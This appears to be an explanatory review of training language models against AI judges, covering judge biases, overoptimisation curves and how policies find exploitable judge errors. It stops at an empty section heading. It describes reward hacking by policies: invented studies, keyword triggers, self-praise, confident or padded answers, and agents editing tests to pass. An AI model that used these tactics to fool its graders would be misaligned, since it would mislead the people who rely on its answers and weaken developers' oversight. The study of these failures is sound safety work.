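# Manipulative persuasion from training against AI judges, and what a varied panel of judges changes

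## How AI feedback becomes a training signal, and what counts as manipulation

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model judges a language model's answers, and those judgments supply the reward for training. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and the model that assesses it the judge. Developers use the method for tasks where no program can check the answer and human readers would be too slow or too expensive. Training then rewards the policy for favourable verdicts, whether or not its answers are good. A policy can learn to get those verdicts by expressing unearned confidence or inventing evidence. Some researchers hope that a panel of different judges would be harder to mislead than a single judge, but that depends largely on how much the judges' mistakes differ.

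RLAIF is adapted from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy trains against the reward model's scores. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic had a language model make some of the comparisons. They gave it two answers to a provocative prompt and a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful answer, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then trained a reward model on a mixture of 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.

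At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared training on AI feedback with training on human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback policy, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, which explains much of why the method spread.

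### One training step

Each training step begins with a prompt. The policy writes several answers to it, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. The judge scores each answer. An update to the policy's parameters then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely in response to similar prompts, and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The policy receives only the scores, with no explanation of why an answer did well.

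A common recipe for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If the judge scores four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a positive advantage raises the probability of the answer's words, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero leaves the policy unchanged. In the basic version, every word of an answer gets the same advantage, so if the fourth answer contains three sound paragraphs and one made-up statistic, the update reinforces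 the statistic too.

The answers are compared only with each other. If all four are poor, training still favors the one that looks best to the judge, and the model learns nothing from the group if all four get the same score. *OR Else* (2026) therefore ties the usefulness of the estimate to the size of the group and the spread of its rewards. How strongly training reinforces an accepted answer also depends on how rare such answers are in the group.

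Most training recipes restrain how much the model changes. GRPO limits how much any one update can change an answer's probability, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, typically the policy before this stage of training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives an objective in which training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the reference model. The divergence measures how differently the two models distribute probability over answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

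The divergence penalty does less to prevent manipulation than one might expect, because it measures only how far the model has moved from its starting point. Suppose the starting model already cites an invented study in support of one answer in ten. Training it to do so every time can add as little as ln 10, or about 2.3 units, of divergence per answer. With β at 0.05, the penalty is about 0.12 of a reward point, while the model gains a full point if the invented study turns a verdict of 0 into a 1. Some developers drop the penalty altogether, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), though there a rule-based checker supplies the reward and the risk is different.

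### What the judge returns

A pairwise preference identifies the better of two answers but doesn't measure how good either one is. Bai and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues in their main experiments, therefore needed the intermediate reward model, which turns many comparisons into a score for a single answer. Lee and colleagues also found that the order in which the judge saw two answers could affect its choice, so they had it compare each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results.

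The reward model learns from answers that the starting policy wrote, but as training changes the policy, its answers become less and less like those. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale". As an alternative, they skipped the reward model and had the judge rate each answer from 1 to 10 during training. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those of a policy trained through a reward model of the same size.

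A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt or type of task. The judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, has the judge mark each criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted average of these marks makes up half the reward, and separate scores for format, citations and use of search make up the rest.

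Rubrics make the judge's criteria clearer, but they also determine what it can overlook. Lambert reprints one for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The four criteria tagged as hard rules cover the number of artefacts, their different cultures and periods, a description of their mysterious origins, and an air of intrigue. Accuracy appears as one word in a lower-priority criterion about clear communication. A response with invented artefacts could satisfy every hard rule if the judge did not look them up.

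The judge may be frozen or trained alongside the policy. A frozen judge's parameters don't change, so throughout the run, the policy can exploit any mistake the judge makes. A co-trained judge may learn to correct its mistakes, but it may also drift with the policy, particularly if the two are one network.

DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with GRPO, then merging what they have learned into one model. Rule-based checkers and test cases provide the reward for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, DeepSeek no longer uses a conventional reward model. It writes rubric-guided training data and jointly trains the policy's own network to answer and to judge answers. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" and says it now needs only a small set of human annotations. Anthropic gave less detail when it published a new constitution for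 its Claude models in January 2026, but wrote that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses.

The share of reinforcement learning that uses AI judges is not public, but the total amount of reinforcement learning is large. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, grows from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

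### Persuasion, manipulation and mistakes

Persuasion is communication that moves a listener towards a conclusion, and much of it is unobjectionable, as when a correct proof convinces a reader. Persuasion becomes manipulative when its methods would work about as well if the conclusion were false. These methods include fabrication, which is presenting as evidence a factual claim that the available evidence does not contain. They also include misrepresenting real evidence and applying pressure, such as insisting that no competent reader could disagree. An honest error, by contrast, is a false statement that results from a mistake in the work, with nothing added to make it look better supported than it is.

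In an invented example of how these relate, a user supplies the abstract of a small drug trial and asks whether the drug lowers blood pressure. According to the abstract, pressure fell by 4 points on the drug and 3 on the placebo, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance 31% of the time if the drug had no effect.

- **Answer A:** "The trial doesn't show that it does. The drug group improved by one point more than the placebo group, which could easily be chance. A larger trial might settle it."
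- **Answer B:** "Yes. Patients on the drug saw a clear 4-point fall, and a follow-up in 900 patients confirmed the effect at one year. Cardiologists now regard the question as settled."

Answer A is right. Answer B leaves out the placebo group, makes up a follow-up trial and claims a consensus without evidence. But B is direct and specific and appears better sourced, so a judge that sees the answers without the abstract has little reason to prefer A. If a third answer had misread 31% as 3.1% and concluded that the drug works, that would have been an honest error.

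If the judge accepts the misread percentage, training reinforces it just as it would reinforce the made-up trial. The definitions also do not require the policy to intend anything; they describe the text and its effect on the judge. Lee and colleagues found a summary, written by a policy trained on human feedback, that said a post's author was 20 years old, which the post neither stated nor implied. This fits the definition of fabrication if the summary presents the age as something the post contains, but nothing suggests that the detail was meant to persuade anyone.

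A model can exploit a judge in many ways that involve no manipulation in this sense, such as padding its answers or producing meaningless strings that happen to trigger a high score. When Bai and colleagues trained their models for too long, the models began adding stock reassurance to most answers to provocative prompts, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". This raised the score without making a false claim about evidence. The distinction matters in practice because a filter that removes gibberish will not catch a well-written citation to a trial that never took place.

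### Telling reward hacking from improvement

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned, without doing the task better. Researchers cannot detect it from the reward curve alone, because reward rises both when answers improve and when the policy gets better at fooling the judge. They therefore need a reference measure, which can be an answer key, a set of human labels or a stronger judge. They keep this measure out of training and use it only to check whether quality rose.

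In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, for example, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy on competition-style mathematics problems with a frozen, weaker model as judge. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. Kenton and colleagues had the correct answers but withheld them from this training. In the ordinary single-policy run, reward kept climbing while accuracy rose and then fell.

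They also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the answer key, which is 1 when the two always match and 0 when they are unrelated. It declined steadily, and they use that decline as their working definition of reward hacking. A drop in accuracy could have other causes, such as an unstable training run. A falling correlation points to the judge as the source of the problem, because it shows the judge getting worse at separating right from wrong among this policy's answers.

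Even so, these curves show only that hacking occurred. Someone has to read the solutions to tell whether the policy was inventing lemmas or just writing in a style the judge liked. The reference measure can also be inaccurate. Lee and colleagues used human preferences as their reference and acknowledged that their trained policies wrote longer answers, which may have swayed the raters. The policies' advantage over the starting model remained after a correction for length.

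The smallest judge they tested agreed with human preferences on summaries only 62.7% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Yet people preferred summaries from the model trained against this judge to the starting model's 68% of the time. So a judge can be wrong quite often and still improve the policy. Its error rate matters less than whether its errors follow a pattern that training can exploit.

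### Why answer keys do not replace judges

An answer key exposes hacking well, and where a good one exists, developers do train on it. This is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Kenton and colleagues point out that AI judges are for tasks without a good key, such as summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values.

Few tasks can be checked fully by a program. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton that shares its title with the paper, gives the example of a coding agent. A program can run the tests, but the user also wants code that other people can maintain and an agent that respects the purpose of the request. An agent that finds a way to edit the tests gets full marks from the checker. Human review doesn't solve this when a single attempt can run to millions of words or word fragments.

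Another drawback of answer keys is that, in the mathematics experiment, training on the key led to a larger gap between reward on the training problems and reward on unseen ones than training on a judge did. The key still gave the highest accuracy of any method tested, so this is not a reason to prefer a judge when a key is available.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person would prefer one answer to another with the probability that an AI would. Any bias in the AI's preferences therefore enters training. When a task has no answer key, developers also can't notice the effect of that bias, because they can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. A run that has passed its best point has a reward curve that looks like that of a run still improving.

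## What AI judges reward besides being right

Even before any policy trains against it, an AI judge accepts some kinds of wrong answer much more readily than others. Sometimes it lacks the skill to check an answer because it could not have done the work itself. In other cases, it favors answers that show signs of credibility, make claims it already treats as true, or are long and neatly formatted. Judges also tend to overrate their own outputs and those of similar models.

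### Answers the judge cannot check

A judge without an answer key has to work out for itself whether an answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, therefore model the judge as a solver. In their model, the judge privately solves a question that has *k* possible answers, gets it right with probability *c*, and accepts a proposed answer only if it matches its own. It then accepts a right answer with probability *c*. If its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, it accepts any given wrong answer with probability (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

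½ + (*ck* − 1) / (2(*k* − 1)).

With four options and *c* = 0.7, the judge accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, which gives 0.8. With *c* = 0.25, the judge is only guessing, which gives 0.5 and means its verdicts carry no information.

Claude Sonnet solved 27% of research mathematics problems with five answer options, where guessing would give 20%. As a judge, it ranked right answers above wrong ones 49% of the time. On factual questions, it solved 57% and ranked the answers correctly about 74% of the time. Chen, Wei and colleagues treat the formula as an upper limit because noise lowers the true figure, as do errors that the judge shares with the policy. One of their five comparisons exceeded the limit, possibly because that test could not separate the judge's skill from the difficulty of the questions.

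The model applies to questions with one right answer. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one when a quick test, such as looking at the units, exposes a mistake. In *Cliff* (2026), two mid-sized models solved fewer mathematics problems than the strongest model tested, but they located the first mistake in other models' solutions about where human experts did. Judges still missed errors in roughly 10% of cases.

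A judge that can solve a problem may not use that ability when judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a problem that GPT-4 solved when asked separately but misjudged after seeing other models' answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined the reasoning behind verdicts on programming problems. In some groups of weaker models, 92–100% of wrong acceptances rested on shortcuts. The most common shortcut was repeating the assessed model's claims as if that were a check, and a policy can improve its account of its work without doing better work.

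### Credibility and confidence

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how much an explanation helps a wrong answer. They gave 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and varied only the explanation. With no explanation, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers on average. An ordinary justification raised this to 70.3%, and step-by-step reasoning to 71.4%. Arguments written to be persuasive were no more effective than ordinary justifications. Generic text that looked like an explanation but was irrelevant to the question made the judges slightly stricter.

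Explanations also led judges to accept more right answers. Cai and colleagues separated two quantities to see what had changed. If *C* is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects and *I* the share of right answers it rejects, then

discriminability = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*I*), and criterion = ½[*z*(*C*) + *z*(*I*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Discriminability measures how well the judge tells right from wrong, and a lower criterion means that it accepts answers more readily. On average, explanations lowered the criterion by 0.39 to 0.45 and left discriminability about the same. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice that the judge had become much worse at catching errors.

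GRPO compares answers only within a group, so the judges' extra leniency largely cancels out in training if all the answers in a group come with equally plausible explanations. If only some do, training favours those answers, whether or not they are right. Knowing the subject gives judges limited protection. On easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations raised the false-positive rate from 16% to 23%. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that rhetorical cues alone can raise judges' scores for wrong mathematics solutions.

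The evidence on confident language is more mixed. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reported that all the judges tested, including GPT-4o, were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, saw a similar penalty in a pilot, but it almost vanished after they fixed faulty templates in their test. Hedging made no meaningful difference when their judge scored short factual answers one at a time, but when it had to choose between two equally correct answers, it picked the more assertive one 1,276 times out of 1,280. On this evidence, training on pairwise preferences is more likely to teach overconfidence than training on separate scores.

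Invented evidence often gets through as well. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested judges on worked solutions with either a made-up supporting fact or a necessary step removed. Only the largest judge, with 26 billion parameters, flagged solutions with made-up facts noticeably more often than intact ones, and it caught just 29.3% of them. Judges passed 78–99% of solutions with a missing step, and the largest did no better than the others. These results did not support the researchers' expectation that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards missing steps. An invented fact is visible on the page, but a judge has to reconstruct the argument to notice a missing step.

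### Agreement with the judge's own beliefs

Training leads a model to treat some claims as true and others as false. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these beliefs affect how models rate arguments. They assembled 27,756 arguments on opposing sides of 1,263 claims, which included matters of opinion, misinformation and harmful statements. They asked 15 models to rate the arguments' persuasiveness from 1 to 7, sometimes telling them to judge the rhetoric whether or not they agreed.

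In one example, an AI judge gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Neither sentence offers any evidence, and human raters gave both a 1. The average gap between such pairs within a category of claims was as high as 3.4 points. Unsupported assertions that matched a model's training could score 6 or 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2.

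Zahraei and colleagues also read the reasoning that models wrote when they gave bare assertions high scores. In 88% of these cases, the model noted that the argument lacked evidence and scored it highly anyway, typically because the claim was generally accepted. In most of the rest, the model credited the argument with a scientific consensus or expert support that the argument never mentioned.

The claims the models favoured were mostly true, so the models' knowledge could explain the preference. To test this, the researchers trained a small model, OLMo 3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising Soriel Anvik, a fictional person about whom there were no facts to learn. Its score for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and its score for a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. These are extreme cases, and the average shifts were about 1.0 to 1.7 points. Training on critical documents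 had the opposite effect. The same preference appeared when models graded essays and judged debates, and asking for explicit reasoning strengthened it in 40% of conditions.

Most of the models in the study are small or a few years old, so the size of the gaps may not carry over to current judges. A preference for true claims is also useful in a judge, up to a point. But if a judge gives full marks to a claim without support, the policy has little incentive to provide any.

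Giving judges the right answer doesn't always solve this. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, told judges to grade answers against a reference answer, then swapped some references for wrong ones. A judge that followed its instructions would have graded just as accurately against the new reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the reference. When the new reference agreed with the judge's mistaken belief, the drop almost disappeared. References are usually right in practice, so the danger is greatest where the judge's knowledge is wrong or out of date.

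### Length and form

AI judges can favor an answer for its formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, a simple code for headings and bullet points. Four of the judges chose the markdown version 73–97% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it 57% of the time on average, so the formatting probably did not make the answers much better.

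The preference for length varies more between models. When Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models tended to choose the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. All five usually preferred a complete answer to one that had been cut off, so they were not judging by length alone. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human annotators in several languages. When people rated two answers as equal and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer one 68.7% of the time.

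The preference for length comes partly from the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that the answers people prefer in training datasets tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Rubrics can also favor length. The same paper cites a study in which criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of those criteria. Longer answers also give a policy more room for supporting claims that nobody checks.

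### What persuades models and what persuades people

Developers use AI judges partly as substitutes for human readers, so it matters whether the same arguments convince both. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared the two using 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their mind. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view.

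The models matched the human outcomes only slightly more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. The models agreed with each other considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

Chen, Chen and Li then looked at which features of a reply were associated with persuasion. The table gives odds ratios, where a value above 1 means replies with more of the feature were more likely to persuade.

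| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to outside sources | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Wording unlike the original post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |

People responded to new material, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the topic and wording of the post. Models also gave more weight to credibility, such as expertise or personal experience. Replies that combined credibility with reasoning and emotion persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66%. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%. The last comparison is uncertain because only about 1% of the replies, or around 60, were purely emotional.

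An argument tuned to a model judge would therefore probably be only partly effective on people. Longer text and more links help persuade both models and people, and a policy can add either without making its argument sounder. Staying close to the reader's wording raises the score from models but makes people less likely to change their minds. Some training against AI judges may thus produce text that scores well but doesn't persuade people.

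This is weak protection, though, because someone defending an opinion on a debate forum is harder to convince than someone asking an AI system for a fact they can't check. The mismatch also makes human review less useful as a test of the judge, since reviewers may see nothing persuasive in the text that raised the judge's score.

The results also depend on the model's role. When the researchers asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, all eight became more resistant to persuasion. A judge in training usually assesses quality or correctness instead of playing either role, so the direction of these differences is more informative than their size.

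### Stronger and reasoning judges

The best judges of 2026 still make several of these errors, but less often. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran tests from the judge-bias catalogue *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) on current models including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These judges rarely changed their verdict when two answers swapped places, a common fault in early judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, whose judges include older and smaller models, the average judge still favoured the first answer in every language.

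Models trained to reason before answering also follow a reference better. When Lee, Hwang and colleagues swapped the references on science questions, Qwen3-30B lost 49 points of accuracy, its reasoning version lost 14, and GPT-5 lost 2. Size alone didn't help, and neither did just asking for reasoning, which increased GPT-4o's loss from 49 points to 66.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found a similar divide when they showed judges the reasoning behind answers to factual questions. Only 23% of the answers were right. Seeing the reasoning raised the false-positive rate of a small judge, Qwen3-8B, from about 50% to 86%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from about 29% to 8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rejected more of the right answers, about 44%, up from 9%. When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every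 judge became more likely to accept the answers.

In tests by Cai and colleagues, the judges Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna caught more wrong answers when they saw explanations, while the open models caught about 20 points fewer. But Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions.

Even frontier judges are limited in what they can check, because the policies they judge improve too. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2 to look for science solutions that reached the right answer by a shortcut, and found that judges miss these on problems they can't solve themselves. A more expensive judge is also not always safer. In a small test for *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a frontier judge praised a bug that also appeared in its own solutions, while a cheaper judge that solved the task in all three attempts did not.

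A judge that can check facts with tools can still be misled. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that confirmed for itself that a database transfer had succeeded, then marked the run as failed because of a false note to the contrary from a supposed expert.

Cost may also keep developers from using the strongest judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing text. These models cost about 37 times less than the 2026 language-model judges, but all eight were biased in at least three of twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

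## How training finds a judge's weak points

A judge's error rate doesn't stay constant during training, so a judge that wrongly accepts one bad answer in fifty at the start may not be good enough to train against. When the policy happens to write an answer the judge overrates, the update makes similar answers more likely. The next batch then contains more of them, the judge overrates those too, and they become more common still. A mistake that affected a handful of answers at the start of a run can affect most of them a few hundred steps later.

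### Choosing the highest score

The judge's score for an answer can be written as a sum:

score = true quality + error.

An answer can score well because it is good or because the judge overrates it, so choosing the highest score selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the shares for the case where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, answers with a score of *s* have an average quality of

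*s* × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. Suppose quality has a variance of 4 and error a variance of 1. An answer that scores 5 points above average is then, on average, 4 points better than the rest and 1 point overrated. If the error also has a variance of 4, only half of the high score reflects quality. (Averaging several judges shrinks the error only where their mistakes differ.)

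A judge like this would be fairly safe to train against. The score would exaggerate the improvement, but quality would still rise whenever the score did. In real training runs, quality often falls while the score rises, so at least one of the assumptions must be false.

The shape of a judge's errors may affect whether training against it improves quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where large overratings quickly become rare as their size grows, with heavy-tailed errors, where large overratings stay more common. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty on drift from the starting model keeps raising quality. But heavy-tailed errors can let a policy get an arbitrarily high average reward with no gain in quality, while staying close to the starting model. For example, an answer overrated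 by 1,000 points adds 10 points to the average reward even if the policy writes it only once in a hundred attempts.

Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed, and they note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. AI judges usually score on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 10, so heavy tails are probably not the main danger in RLAIF. The independence assumption is weaker, because judges overrate particular kinds of answer and a policy can learn to write them.

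### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the first careful measurements of how quality rises and falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised policies from the GPT-3 series against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

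They tried two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without training anything. The other was reinforcement learning. If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score was close to

- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

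In both formulas, α sets how much quality rises per unit of distance early on, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, quality peaks 2.5 points above the start at *d* = 5 and is back at its starting level by *d* = 10. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more slowly.

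Gao and colleagues attribute the decline, and therefore most of β, to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy that scores longer answers higher may keep doing so long after extra length stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β. In their experiments, a penalty on divergence didn't improve the curve but made training settle at an earlier point on it, much as stopping the run sooner would.

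More preference data also delays the decline, but the returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Increasing *M* from 600 to 300,000 raises √log *M* only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The formula accounted for 95–99% of the variation in the best gold score they reached, although plain log *M* did about as well with their smallest proxy. They selected and reweighted sampled answers rather than training a policy.

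The curves show how much quality a developer may lose, but not which mistake the policy will exploit. Gao and colleagues also considered the policies behind these curves too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the formulas might not hold for stronger policies.

### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, confirm that the structure of a judge's errors matters more than their rate. Suppose a judge accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, at random. A right answer then earns, on average,

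*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

more than a wrong one. If both error rates are 20%, *J* is 0.6, so the learning signal is weaker but still points the right way. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. The policy's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the reversals. Another model collapsed at 30%, so this tolerance has limits.

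If the judge accepts wrong answers that have some recognisable feature, the policy can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi call such a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the feature often enough for training to reinforce it. Random mistakes by the judge have no such feature for the policy to learn.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and a checker they could corrupt. Random errors mostly slowed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy opened with that word, mostly kept doing correct arithmetic, and stopped improving early. When the trigger was "python", the policy began to write computer code followed by an arbitrary number presented as the code's output, and its accuracy ended near zero. The invented output closely resembles fabricated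 evidence, but the checker was only searching for a keyword, so the policy learned to produce it without having to persuade anyone.

The two triggers tend to appear in answers of different quality. Egashira and colleagues measured this by averaging the advantages that an error-free checker would have given to all the answers containing a trigger. A positive average means the trigger tends to appear in better answers. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and common ones with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average usually faded, but rare ones with a positive average could still spread, because training reinforced them along with the correct work around them.

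Using the error-free checker on one step in ten largely prevented the plateaus, and using it on every second step prevented collapse. In most cases, the policy still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) rewarded features closer to persuasive wording. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction-following and health questions. The reward was a rubric score from an AI judge, plus half a point if a second judge detected a chosen feature: particular words, a set format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting between step 68 and step 478.

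Within each dataset, the policy found a feature sooner if it had appeared more often in good answers early in training. It found self-praise last in both datasets, at steps 460 and 478. Self-praise had at first been more common in poor answers than in good ones. Training with the self-praise bonus still lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without any bonus raised it to 47.4. A guaranteed half-point is much cruder than a real judge's leniency, so the order in which the policy found the features is more informative than the step numbers.

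### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict before training which of a real judge's mistakes a policy would exploit first. Their predictor, exposure, is how often the policy produces a pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Exposure multiplied by the number of answers in a training step gives the expected number of times the pattern is rewarded in that step.

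With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.61). A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. Training therefore rewards the first pattern more often, but a developer who tested only the judge would worry about the second because its acceptance rate is higher.

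Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. The only reward came from a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer. They tracked 14 crude patterns, including stray symbols, random characters and claims that the answer was correct with no real work on the problem. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks.

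By itself, the policy produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, far too few for training to pick up within 300 steps. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns beforehand by fine-tuning the policy on examples. They seeded some patterns more than others, so that the most frequent pattern wasn't always the one the judge accepted most readily.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs with seven judges. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first exploited in all 12. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate was first in only 6, and the one the policy produced most often was first in only 2. Doubling a pattern's exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it, as one would expect if a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before the policy starts to exploit it.

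In the main runs, the seeded patterns had replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues ran six more with only two patterns each, making up 3–3.8% of the examples, and exposure again predicted which pattern would be exploited first in every run. Two of these runs resembled the worked example. In both, the researchers seeded one pattern at 2%, which the judge accepted 61% of the time, and another at 1%, which it accepted 90% of the time. When they sampled the policy before training, the second pattern was rarer than intended, appearing in about 0.5% of answers. The pattern seeded at 2% took off at step 60 in one run and step 50 in the other.

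In one of those two runs, the second pattern later overtook the first. Once most answers in a group use the first pattern, the group's average acceptance rate approaches 61%, and only answers the judge accepts more often still have an advantage. In the other run, the second pattern had already disappeared from the policy's answers, so it could not spread. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but over a long run the judge's false-positive rate probably matters more, provided the policy keeps producing the pattern.

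Blocking a known pattern may not solve the problem. When the researchers added a rule to reject the first exploited pattern and repeated the run, a different pattern took its place only 10 or 20 steps later.

### Hard prompts and easy prompts

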